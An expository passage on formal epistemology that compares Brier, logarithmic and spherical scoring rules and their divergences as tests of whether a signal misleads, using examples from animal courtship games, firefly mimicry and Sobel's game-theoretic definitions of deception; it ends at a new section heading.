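# How the choice of scoring rule or divergence changes which messages count as misleading

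## Measuring whether a message misleads

Formal epistemologists and researchers who study signalling call a message misleading when it makes the listener's beliefs less accurate. By this definition, a true message can mislead, and a false message does not mislead if nobody believes it. Applying the definition requires a scoring rule, which grades beliefs for accuracy. Statisticians and philosophers mostly use the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. These agree on many messages but not all, so the choice of rule can determine whether a speaker counts as having misled someone. Biologists who study animal signals face the same problem, as do researchers who test language models for honesty.

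A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and a *partition* is a list of options of which exactly one is true. A detective who knows that exactly one of Tom, Dick and Harry committed a murder has a partition of three options, and might have a credence of 1/2 in Tom and 1/4 in each of the others. Credences over a partition add up to 1, so if one rises, at least one other must fall.

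Measurement treats a message as a change in the listener's credences, from the *prior*, held before the message arrives, to the *posterior*, held afterwards. Most of the literature assumes that the listener updates by conditionalization, which sets the new credence in each option to the old credence in that option given what the message revealed. If the detective learns only that Harry was abroad, the credence in Harry drops from 1/4 to zero and the other credences grow in proportion, to 2/3 for Tom and 1/3 for Dick.

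### Three scoring rules

A set of credences is completely accurate if it assigns 1 to the true option and 0 to all the others. A *scoring rule* measures how far a set of credences falls short of this once the truth is known. Scores here measure inaccuracy, so lower is better.

Not just any function will do. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, set out the requirement that most people in the field regard as essential, which goes by the name of *strict propriety*. Write $b$ for a set of credences, $b_i$ for the credence in option $i$, and $I_i(b)$ for the inaccuracy of $b$ when option $i$ is true. A rule is strictly proper if, for any two different sets of credences $b$ and $b'$,

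$$\sum_i b_i\, I_i(b) \;<\; \sum_i b_i\, I_i(b').$$

The left side is the inaccuracy that a person with credences $b$ expects from $b$, and the right side is the inaccuracy they expect from $b'$. Under a strictly proper rule, people expect their current credences to be less inaccurate than any others until new evidence comes in. Lewis and Fallis point out that beliefs would be unstable without this property, because a person could lower their expected inaccuracy by changing their mind for no reason.

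One natural-looking rule measures inaccuracy as 1 minus the credence in the true option. Under this rule, someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in two options expects an inaccuracy of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they keep those credences, but only 0.3 if they become certain of the likelier option. Trying to minimise expected inaccuracy would therefore make them far too confident.

Blackwell and Drucker (2019) object that strict propriety forbids people from correcting a past mistake in their own reasoning without new evidence. Lewis and Fallis reply that the objection does not apply to ordinary inquiries where nobody has made such a mistake, and those are the cases that matter here.

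All three of the standard rules are strictly proper. The Brier rule, also known as the quadratic rule, adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth value of its option:

$$I_i(b) = (1-b_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j^2.$$

If Tom did it, the detective's credences of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) score 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or about 0.38. The logarithmic rule is

$$I_i(b) = -\ln b_i,$$

which gives −ln(1/2), about 0.69. The spherical rule divides the credence in the true option by the length of the whole credence vector and subtracts the result from 1:

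$$I_i(b) = 1 - \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

The length of the detective's vector is √(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16), about 0.61, and the inaccuracy comes out at about 0.18.

The logarithmic rule depends only on the credence in the true option. The Brier and spherical rules also depend on how the remaining credence is distributed over the false options, and they give a better score when it is spread out than when it is concentrated.

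Proper scoring rules were originally meant to encourage honest forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950 because he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Good introduced the logarithmic rule in 1952, and the spherical rule comes from Roby's work in psychology in 1964. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really think. Using the same formulas to score a listener's credences after someone else has spoken is a different task, and the rules' original purpose doesn't guarantee that they suit it.

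Published scores also follow different conventions. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) warns that some versions of the Brier rule average over the options instead of adding, which divides every score by the number of options. McCutcheon notes that with two options many people use half the sum. These conventions affect how big the difference between two sets of credences looks, but not which set is more accurate on the Brier rule.

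### Skyrms's test and its repair

The accuracy test for misleading messages grew out of a dispute about deception in animals. Philosophers traditionally defined deception as causing a false belief on purpose, which excludes many cases. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold. An insect that has evolved to look like something else has no intentions about anyone's beliefs.

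In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives an account of deception meant to cover even bacteria. On his account, a sender deceives a receiver when the signal misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from that. The benefit, like intent in the older definition, explains why the misleading signal persists, so the error is no accident. Misleading on its own requires neither intent nor benefit. An honest mistake can mislead, and so can a fair coin that lands heads five times in front of someone who wonders whether it is biased. From what they believed beforehand, that observer could expect the tosses to improve their credences. They update correctly, yet end up further from the truth.

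A state is one option in the partition. Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, present one of the games in the book as a story about courtship. Females of some species come in three equally common types: terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. Terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, and aquatic females have their own. When a male receives the shared signal, his probabilities for the three types change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and he chooses to mate on the beach, where both remaining types can mate. If the female is amphibious, she gets a payoff of 10 and he gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 if he had known her type. On Skyrms's test she has misled him, because his probability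 that she is terrestrial has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. She has also deceived him, because she benefits at his expense. Skyrms used a modified version of the game, in which every signal works like this, to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

Fallis and Lewis think the test counts far too many messages as misleading. If state 1 is true and some evidence moves a receiver's probabilities for the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), the evidence misleads by Skyrms's standard, because state 2 is false and has become more probable. If more evidence then moves the receiver back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that evidence also misleads, because state 3 is false and has become more probable. Fallis and Lewis concede that this is not a contradiction, but it is strange for a test of movement away from the truth to count both a step and its exact reversal as misleading.

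If the receiver instead moves from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), this step also misleads, because the probability of state 3, which is false, rises from 1/5 to 1/4. But the two steps together take the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises the probability of the true state and lowers that of both false states. By Skyrms's own standard, the combined change therefore does not mislead, even though each step does.

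Their diagnosis rests on an example in which a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a passer-by look under the third, which is empty. The passer-by's credences about where the ball is move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two cups whose credence rose is also empty, so the peek was misleading by Skyrms's test. But the passer-by has learned only something true, that the ball is not under the third cup. The credence for the other empty cup rose only because credences must add up to 1, and it rose in the same proportion as the credence for the cup with the ball.

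The male who receives the shared courtship signal makes the same move. If the peek does not mislead, neither does the signal, and the case against Kant fails. Similarly, monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant and look alike, so seeing a monarch raises the probability that a viceroy is present. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) say in *Deception as Mimicry* that it is a mistake to call this deception, because the resemblance only hides part of the truth.

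Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's thought that misleading means moving away from the truth and replace the way of measuring it. A signal misleads, they propose, if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. With state 1 true, the sets of credences in these examples have the following inaccuracies:

| Credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
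| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

On every rule, the move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) lowers inaccuracy and the move back raises it, so only the move back misleads. Whenever a rule gives each set of credences a single inaccuracy score, a step and its reversal cannot both raise inaccuracy, and two steps that each raise it cannot lower it overall. The peek under the cup also lowers inaccuracy on all three rules.

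Fallis and Lewis do not say which of the three rules is right. Their examples do not require a choice, but the rules can disagree about other messages that rule out a false option. They remark that the logarithmic rule would have suited Skyrms, who elsewhere in the book measures information with the closely related Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under the logarithmic rule, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state, so Skyrms would have needed only that half of his original test.

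Under the repair, a message can replace a correct best guess with a wrong one and still not mislead. Ahmadian discusses a forecast of (0.51, 0.49, 0) that narrowly favours the wrong option. If option 2 is true, it scores 0.52 on the Brier rule, where lower is better, and so beats a forecast that scores 0.65 but favours the right option. Credences of (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) would score 0.65. A listener who moves from those credences to (0.51, 0.49, 0) no longer favours the right answer, but raises their credence in it from 0.34 to 0.49 and rules out one false option. Inaccuracy also falls on the logarithmic and spherical rules. Whether this is a defect depends on what the listener needs, since someone who has to bet everything on a single option may well feel misled.

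### The firefly

Fallis and Lewis themselves accept a more serious drawback. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species, including some in the genus *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) treats this aggressive mimicry as a case study in deception, and Skyrms offered it as an obvious example.

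The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives numbers for a simplified version. A male exploring a patch of forest starts with credences of 1/3 that it holds a mate, 1/6 that it holds a predator and 1/2 that it holds nothing. As long as only mates flash, a flash justifies certainty that a mate is there. When the first predator copies the signal, the flash misleads the male by anyone's standard, because his credences move to (1, 0, 0) when the patch actually holds a predator, and his Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.06 to 2, the worst possible score.

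Over many generations, however, the males' responses adjust to mimics. At equilibrium mates and predators both flash, so a flash rules out the empty patch and leaves the odds between mate and predator at two to one. The male's credences therefore move to (2/3, 1/3, 0). If a predator sent the flash, he flies to his death, but his inaccuracy still falls from 1.06 to 0.89 on the Brier rule, from 1.79 to 1.10 on the logarithmic rule and from 0.73 to 0.55 on the spherical rule.

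This case is like the shell game. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the mimic's flash at equilibrium does not mislead and, because they take misleading to be necessary for deception, that it does not deceive either. They grant that it seems deceptive and are willing to call it sneaky. They consider two ways to avoid the conclusion and reject both. Dropping accuracy from the definition of misleading would imply that the peek under the cup misleads. Dropping misleading from the definition of deception, so that it is enough to prevent someone from becoming better informed, would erase the difference between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark.

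Skyrms returned to the firefly in *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019), which separates the information a signal carries from its content. The information is whatever the signal correlates with, which for the flash is "mate or predator". They propose that the content comes from the contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest. The word "wolf" does not get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf, even if false cries outnumber true ones. By the same reasoning, the flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", so it is false when a *Photuris* female sends it.

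This seems right about deception, and it explains why biologists call the mimic a deceiver without checking whether the population has reached equilibrium. By 2021 the original critics, Fallis and Lewis, had moved the same way. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers its own account of content, on which the mimic both misleads and deceives. Artiga and Paternotte likewise make false content essential to deception. But the male's credences still became more accurate, whatever the flash meant. A signal can be false without making the receiver less accurate, and a scoring rule can detect only the loss of accuracy.

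### Whether a message misleads, and how much

Conversely, some signals clearly mislead but may not deceive. Fallis and Lewis construct a game with two equally likely types of female, terrestrial and amphibious. Terrestrial females send one of the signals twice as often as amphibious females do. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's credence that she is amphibious drops from 1/2 to 1/3, which is a loss of accuracy on any measure. She earns 4 but would have earned 0 if he had known her type, so on Skyrms's account she has deceived him. But another available signal would have left his credences unchanged and earned her 12. In the standard model of how such strategies evolve, the misleading signal would become rarer over time. Sending it could be a mistake, and comparing the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew everything cannot rule that out.

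In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a different doubt about inferring bad faith from a single signal. He returns to Skyrms's three-type courtship game and designs a signalling scheme halfway between the best one for the females and the best one for the males, about as fair a compromise as the game permits. One signal in that scheme moves the male's probabilities for the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). Amphibious females sometimes send this signal, and when they do, it lowers the probability of the true state, which is the second. Inaccuracy rises by 0.31 on the Brier rule, 0.11 on the logarithmic rule and 0.18 on the spherical rule. The signal therefore misleads on all three rules, even though Martínez sees the scheme as cooperative.

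All three figures are above zero, which is enough to show that the signal misleads. They do not show that it misleads more on the Brier rule than on the logarithmic rule, because the rules have different scales. Many authors halve the Brier score, for example, and doing so would change the first figure even though the fireflies' behavior stayed the same.

Two messages' inaccuracy scores can be compared under the same rule, but that comparison doesn't settle whether either message misleads. Suppose a second signal moves the male from the same prior to (0.36, 0.28, 0.36), again with state 2 true. It also misleads under all three rules. Under the logarithmic rule, it is worse than the first signal, which led to (0.7, 0.3, 0), with an inaccuracy of 1.27 against 1.20, because it leaves slightly less credence in the truth. Under the Brier and spherical rules, the first signal is worse, with 0.98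 against 0.78 and 0.61 against 0.52 respectively, because it puts so much credence on a single false state.

Waghmare and Ziegel observe that strictly proper scoring rules all rank the true distribution first but can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The only solution they see is to choose the rule with the application in mind. A claim that one message misleads more than another therefore needs to specify the scoring rule.

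## From scoring rules to distances between beliefs, and where they all agree

So far we have compared the listener's credences with the truth, but speakers often do not know the truth. Suppose a forecaster who thinks rain is 20% likely tells a friend "it will almost certainly stay dry." The forecaster can check whether the friend's credence in rain is now near 20%, but cannot check it against tomorrow's weather. This comparison requires a distance between two sets of credences, neither of which has to be certain. Every strictly proper scoring rule provides such a distance, and the shape of that distance explains why the rules disagree about some messages and must agree about others.

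### From a score to a divergence

Let $p$ and $q$ be two sets of credences over the same partition. Someone with credences $p$ does not know which option is true, but can still calculate the inaccuracy to expect from $q$, which is $\sum_i p_i I_i(q)$. Strict propriety guarantees that this number is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. The *divergence* of $q$ from $p$ is the extra inaccuracy that a person with credences $p$ expects from holding $q$ instead:

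$$D(p,q) = \sum_i p_i\, I_i(q) - \sum_i p_i\, I_i(p).$$

The divergence between two sets of credences is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. For example, a detective with credences of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in Tom, Dick and Harry expects a Brier inaccuracy of 0.625 from those credences and 0.667 from an even spread of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The divergence is the difference, about 0.042.

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters because $p$ supplies the probabilities for the expectation, so swapping them measures something different. Notation also varies. Waghmare and Ziegel, for example, write the forecast first and the distribution it should match second.

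The divergence also has a geometric form. Let $G(p)$ be minus the inaccuracy that $p$ expects of itself:

$$G(p) = -\sum_i p_i\, I_i(p).$$

Statisticians call $-G$ the *entropy* of the rule. For fixed $q$, the expected inaccuracy $\sum_i p_i I_i(q)$ is a linear function of $p$. By propriety, the entropy at each $p$ is the minimum of these functions over all $q$. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses this to give a short proof that the entropy is concave, since a minimum of linear functions is always concave. $G$ is therefore convex, like a bowl.

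Turned upside down, the flat graph that belongs to $q$ touches the bowl at $q$ and lies below it everywhere else. In other words, it is the bowl's tangent at $q$. If $\nabla G(q)$ stands for the slopes of $G$ at $q$, the divergence becomes

$$D(p,q) = G(p) - G(q) - \nabla G(q)\cdot(p-q).$$

This is the height of the bowl at $p$ above the tangent at $q$. Mathematicians call a gap of this kind a *Bregman divergence*.

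The correspondence also runs the other way. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that, for two options, a function is the divergence of some proper rule if and only if it is the Bregman divergence of some convex function. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) states a general version for differentiable rules. Choosing a strictly proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a strictly convex function. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first general characterization, for finitely many outcomes, to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

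### Three bowls

Under the Brier rule, people with credences $p$ expect an inaccuracy of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ from them, so $G(p) = \sum_i p_i^2 - 1$. The slope of $q_i^2$ is $2q_i$, and each option contributes $p_i^2 - q_i^2 - 2q_i(p_i - q_i)$ to the divergence, which simplifies to $(p_i - q_i)^2$. The Brier divergence is therefore the squared straight-line distance between the two sets of credences:

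$$D(p,q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

For the logarithmic rule, $G(p) = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The slope at $q_i$ is $\ln q_i + 1$. Because both sets of credences add up to 1, the constant drops out and leaves

$$D(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence.

For the spherical rule, write $\lVert p\rVert$ for the length of the credence vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$. Then $G(p) = \lVert p\rVert - 1$, and the slopes of the length at $q$ are $q/\lVert q\rVert$. Substituting these gives

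$$D(p,q) = \lVert p\rVert - \frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert q\rVert} = \lVert p\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and $q$. The Brier divergence depends on how far apart the ends of the two vectors are, whereas the spherical divergence depends on how far apart their directions are, multiplied by the length of $p$.

The divergences between the detective's credences and the even spread are 0.042 (Brier), 0.059 (KL) and 0.035 (spherical). Like the scores, these figures are on different scales.

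### Misleading relative to a benchmark

A message's misleadingness can now be defined as the change in the listener's distance from a *benchmark*:

$$M = D(\text{benchmark}, \text{posterior}) - D(\text{benchmark}, \text{prior}).$$

The message misleads if $M$ is positive. If the benchmark is certainty of the true option, $D$ is the inaccuracy of the listener's credences, because certainty of the truth has zero inaccuracy under all three rules. $M$ is then the rise in inaccuracy, and the definition reduces to Fallis and Lewis's test.

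The benchmark can instead be the speaker's own credences $p$. The inaccuracy that $p$ expects of itself then appears in both terms and cancels:

$$M = \sum_i p_i\,\big[I_i(\text{posterior}) - I_i(\text{prior})\big].$$

A message's misleadingness relative to the speaker's credences is the rise in the listener's inaccuracy that the speaker expects. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.9 that a road is open and tells a listener so, and the listener's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the road is closed, the message misleads relative to the truth, but relative to the speaker's credences it could not have done better. A test of honesty would normally use the speaker's credences as the benchmark, and a test of whether the listener was well served would use the truth.

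Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, separate two similar kinds of failure in a language model that they train to search for news and forecast events. They compare three sets of probabilities: those supported by all the available news, those supported by the articles the model found, and those the model reports. The model's average shortfall is the divergence between the first and second sets plus the divergence between the second and third. So a model that searches badly can report exactly what its evidence supports and still be far from the best available forecast. Likewise, a speaker's credences can be the right benchmark for sincerity even if they are a poor benchmark for the truth.

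### Thresholds

With two options, the listener's credence in the first determines the credence in the second, so a single number describes each set of credences. From here on, $p$ and $q$ are those numbers in the two-option case. A theorem that Schervish published in 1989 lets us break the divergence down into contributions from individual decisions.

Levinstein's *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. With a credence of $x$ in rain, she expects to lose $2 - x$ if she takes the umbrella and $4x$ if she doesn't, so she takes it only when $x$ is above 2/5. For this decision, it matters only whether her credence is above or below 2/5.

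Suppose a speaker's credence in rain is 0.7 and Alice's is 0.3. Alice leaves the umbrella at home. Calculated with the speaker's credence, her expected loss is 2.8, but it would have been 1.3 if she had taken the umbrella. Acting on her own credence therefore raises her expected loss by 1.5, which is the stakes of the decision (5) times the distance between the speaker's credence and the threshold (0.3). If Alice's credence had been 0.5, she would have taken the umbrella, as the speaker would have, and the difference between their credences would not have raised her expected loss.

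The divergence adds up such costs over every threshold $t$ that lies between the two credences:

$$D(p,q) = \int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} |p-t|\; G''(t)\,dt.$$

The weight $G''(t)$ is the curvature of the bowl at $t$. It represents the stakes, or how much it matters to be on the right side of that threshold. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) notes that the weight determines the rule completely, apart from constants. Levinstein chooses the weights according to the decisions a person expects to face, but the formula holds even if nobody has a decision to make.

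The three rules have these weights:

| Rule | Weight $G''(t)$ | At $t=0.01$ | At $t=0.1$ | At $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $4$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logarithmic | $1/(t(1-t))$ | 101 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Spherical | $(t^2+(1-t)^2)^{-3/2}$ | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 |

Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* gives the Brier weight as 2 because it scores only one of the two credences, which changes only the scale.

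The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so the penalty for an error of a given size is the same anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithmic rule puts most weight near 0 and 1, where unlikely events are distinguished from extremely unlikely ones. The spherical rule puts most weight near 1/2, where the listener's best guess switches between the two options.

The differences can be large. Suppose one listener's credence is 0.50 when the benchmark is 0.51, and another's is 0.0001 when the benchmark is 0.01. Each is off by about one percentage point, and the Brier divergence is about 0.0002 for both. The KL divergence is 0.0002 for the first listener and 0.036 for the second, about 180 times as much. The spherical divergence is larger for the first listener, by a factor of nearly three.

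### Two options and a known truth

Despite these differences, there are cases in which the weights cannot affect the verdict. Suppose there are two options and the first is true, so that the benchmark is 1. The formula becomes

$$D(1,q) = \int_q^1 (1-t)\,G''(t)\,dt.$$

If a message raises $q$, some thresholds drop out of the range and no new ones enter it. A strictly proper rule's weights are never negative, and never zero over a whole interval of thresholds, so the total falls. If a message lowers $q$, the total rises. All strictly proper rules therefore agree that a message about two options misleads exactly when it lowers the listener's credence in the true one. This is why we didn't need to choose a rule for the courtship game with only terrestrial and amphibious females.

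The same reasoning applies to an uncertain benchmark, as long as the listener's credence moves towards it without passing it. If the benchmark is 0.7, a move from 0.3 to 0.5 is an improvement on every strictly proper rule. Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this property *order-sensitivity*. It means that a forecast between the correct value and another forecast gets a better expected score than that other forecast. They note that, for single-number forecasts, it follows from the general counterpart of strict propriety under weak conditions.

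*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) reaches a similar result for forecasts of quantiles and of expectiles, which include the ordinary mean, using a method close to the threshold formula. It builds scoring functions by mixing elementary ones, each with a single threshold, using positive weights. The elementary functions are all order-sensitive, so the mixtures are too.

### A straight move towards the truth

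With three or more options, credences can move in many directions, and there is no longer a single scale on which one set of credences lies between two others. Agreement is still guaranteed on a straight line. Let the listener's credences travel from $q$ directly towards the benchmark $p$, and let $s$ be the fraction of the way covered, from 0 to 1. Write $g(s)$ for the height of the bowl along this path, $G(q + s(p-q))$. The divergence that remains is

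$$g(1) - g(s) - (1-s)\,g'(s).$$

Differentiating with respect to $s$, the two terms in $g'(s)$ cancel, and the rate of change is

$$-(1-s)\,g''(s).$$

Since $G$ is convex, $g''(s)$ is never negative, so the divergence never rises. For a strictly proper rule, $G$ is strictly convex and $g''(s)$ cannot stay at zero over any stretch of the path, so the divergence falls along the whole path. The argument requires only that the rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable.

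If the benchmark is certainty of the truth, a straight move raises the credence in the true option and shrinks the credence in every false option by the same proportion. With option 1 true, a listener who starts with an even spread over three options and ends up at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has made a straight move. The peek under the cup isn't a straight move, because it drops the credence in one false option to zero and raises the credence in the other. All three standard rules count the peek as an improvement, but that doesn't follow from the straight-line argument.

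This guarantee is narrow, and it doesn't cover a message that moves the listener almost straight towards the truth but reduces the probability of one false option by a slightly larger proportion than another's. Under a given smooth rule, such a message will usually still count as an improvement if the deviation is small, but how small it must be depends on the rule.

### Sobel's definition of deception

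Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) defines deception without using a scoring rule, and one of its definitions picks out exactly these straight lines. It compares the beliefs a message produces with those another available message would have produced. The message sent is *strongly deceptive* if the other message would have put the listener on the straight line between the beliefs they now have and certainty of the truth. Every smooth strictly proper rule then scores the listener as less accurate after the message sent than they would have been after the other one.

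Sobel observes that with two states, if two messages produce different beliefs, one belief is always closer to the truth in this sense. With more states, three sets of beliefs are unlikely to line up, so strongly deceptive messages are unusual. Scoring rules show a similar pattern, since they have to agree about two options but can disagree much more about three.

He also connects the definition to harm. If a strongly deceptive message changes what the listener does, and the listener responds optimally to their beliefs, they end up worse off than after the other message, whatever their preferences. Conversely, a message that does this kind of harm under every set of preferences must be strongly deceptive. The same condition therefore explains why all the rules agree and why the harm extends to every kind of decision-maker.

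Sobel's main definition is weaker. A message is *deceptive* if the listener's resulting beliefs are a blend of the beliefs another message would have produced and some beliefs that rule out the truth. Suppose option 1 is true and a speaker could have left a listener with credences of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The speaker instead sends a message that leaves them with (0.16, 0.56, 0.28). That is a blend of 80% of the first set and 20% of certainty in option 3, so the message is deceptive. The inaccuracies are:

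| Credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), after the other message | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| (0.16, 0.56, 0.28), after the message sent | 1.10 | 1.83 | 0.75 |

The logarithmic rule always agrees with Sobel here, because blending in beliefs that rule out the truth lowers the credence in the true option. The spherical rule also always agrees, because its score depends only on the ratio of each false credence to the true one, and blending lowers none of these ratios and raises at least one. But on the Brier rule, the deceptive message in this example leaves the listener more accurate. The credence in option 2 drops from 0.7 to 0.56, which improves the Brier score by more than the other two changes worsen it.

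Sobel's approach also uses a different baseline from the measure $M$. Sobel compares a message with what another message would have achieved, whereas $M$ compares the listener's posterior with the prior. Sobel considers using the prior and gives two reasons against it. With that baseline, a message could count as deceptive even if the listener would have formed the same beliefs whatever the sender said, and outside equilibrium a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving.

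The choice of baseline matters for partial disclosure. The signal that terrestrial and amphibious females share makes the male's beliefs more accurate than his prior, so Fallis and Lewis say it does not mislead. But if an amphibious female could have sent a signal that revealed her type, the shared signal is deceptive on Sobel's definition. Fallis and Lewis would call her use of the shared signal keeping the male in the dark. A scoring rule gives Sobel's comparison if we replace the prior in $M$ with the beliefs that the other message would have produced. The conditions for agreement stay the same because they apply to any two sets of credences.

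### An argument that picks no measure

Sometimes a verdict seems clear even though the credences have not moved in a straight line. Fallis and Lewis give an example from the three-type courtship game. Terrestrial females send one signal seven times out of nine, amphibious females send it two times out of nine, and aquatic females never send it. When the male receives it, his credences move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is amphibious, his credence in the truth has dropped from 1/3 to 2/9, but he has also correctly ruled out that she is aquatic. Fallis and Lewis want to show that he has been misled without first settling which measure of inaccuracy is right.

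They do this by introducing a third set of credences, (2/3, 1/3, 0). They argue that it is more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0) because it gives the true option more credence and gives neither false option any more. The even spread also gives the true option 1/3, and differs from the third set only in how it divides the other 2/3 between the false options. Epistemologists disagree about whether that division affects accuracy. If it doesn't, the two are equally accurate. If it does, the even spread is more accurate because it doesn't put all the misplaced credence on one false option. Either way, the even spread is at least as accurate as (2/3, 1/3, 0) and therefore more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0), so the signal misleads.

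The three standard rules bear this out, with option 2 true:

| Credences | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 1.21 | 1.50 | 0.73 |

The first step relies on the principle that raising the credence in the true option without raising it in any false one makes credences more accurate. Joyce defends a similar requirement, which he calls *truth-directedness*. Fallis and Lewis caution that a strictly proper rule need not respect it.

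A map shows how a rule could fail to do this. A treasure is in the middle one of three towns. The second town is 10 km east of it, and the third is 10 km west and 1 km north. Someone's credences about which town holds the treasure determine a weighted average of the towns' positions, and that person's inaccuracy is the squared distance from this average to the treasure. This rule is strictly proper because the towns do not lie on one line, so different credences always give different average positions.

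Someone with a credence of 0.2 in the middle town and 0.4 in each of the others has an average position only 0.4 km from the treasure, and an inaccuracy of 0.16. If they move all their credence in the western town to the middle one, their credence in the truth triples to 0.6 and their credence in the eastern town stays the same. But their average position is now 4 km from the treasure and their inaccuracy is 16, because the error to the west no longer offsets the error to the east. The rule is reasonable for grading a guess about location, but not for grading beliefs about which town has the treasure.

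In the courtship example, every strictly proper rule must still count the first step as an improvement. The third option has zero credence both before and after, so only the credences in the other two change, and the move from (7/9, 2/9, 0) to (2/3, 1/3, 0) is straight towards the truth.

The second step is more vulnerable, because it assumes that all false options matter equally. A Brier rule that multiplies the squared error on the third option by 10 is still strictly proper, but it gives the even spread an inaccuracy of 1.67 and (7/9, 2/9, 0) an inaccuracy of 1.21, so the signal no longer counts as misleading. Lewis and Fallis discuss an even more lopsided rule, in which the proposition that squirrels eat nuts counts a million times as much as any other. They conclude that a function can be strictly proper without measuring accuracy, which seems right. Their argument about the courtship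 signal therefore holds under all three standard rules, but it requires excluding lopsided rules like these.

### Overshooting an uncertain benchmark

With two options, disagreement requires an uncertain benchmark. Return to the forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.2. The friend starts with a credence of 0.38, hears that it will almost certainly stay dry, and ends up at 0.05. The friend was 18 percentage points too high and is now 15 points too low. The divergences from the forecaster's credences are:

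| Friend's credence in rain | Brier | KL | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, before the message | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| 0.05, after the message | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.015 |
| Change ($M$) | −0.020 | +0.064 | −0.023 |

The message moved the friend's beliefs closer to the forecaster's as measured by the Brier and spherical distances, but it nearly doubled the KL distance and so was misleading by that measure.

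The threshold weights explain the reversal. Before the message, the thresholds between the two people's credences ran from 0.2 to 0.38, and afterwards they run from 0.05 to 0.2. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so the shorter range gives the smaller divergence. The logarithmic weight rises from about 4 at 0.38 to 21 at 0.05, enough to make the divergence larger despite the shorter range. The spherical weight falls from 2.6 at 0.38 to 1.2 at 0.05, so the divergence shrinks by a larger proportion than under the Brier rule.

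The same thing happens whenever a message moves a listener's credence from one side of an uncertain benchmark to the other. The range of thresholds between the credence and the benchmark before the message does not overlap with the range after it. Some strictly proper rule will therefore put enough weight on the first range to count the message as an improvement, and another will put enough on the second to count it as misleading. This cannot happen when there are two options and the truth is the benchmark, because no credence can go past 0 or 1.

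This leaves room for abuse, because anyone who already knows the friend's two credences can choose the rule according to whether they want the forecaster to count as misleading. Fissler and Ziegel recommend that evaluators fix the scoring function before they look at the data and tell the forecasters which one it is.

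## True statements that rule out a false option

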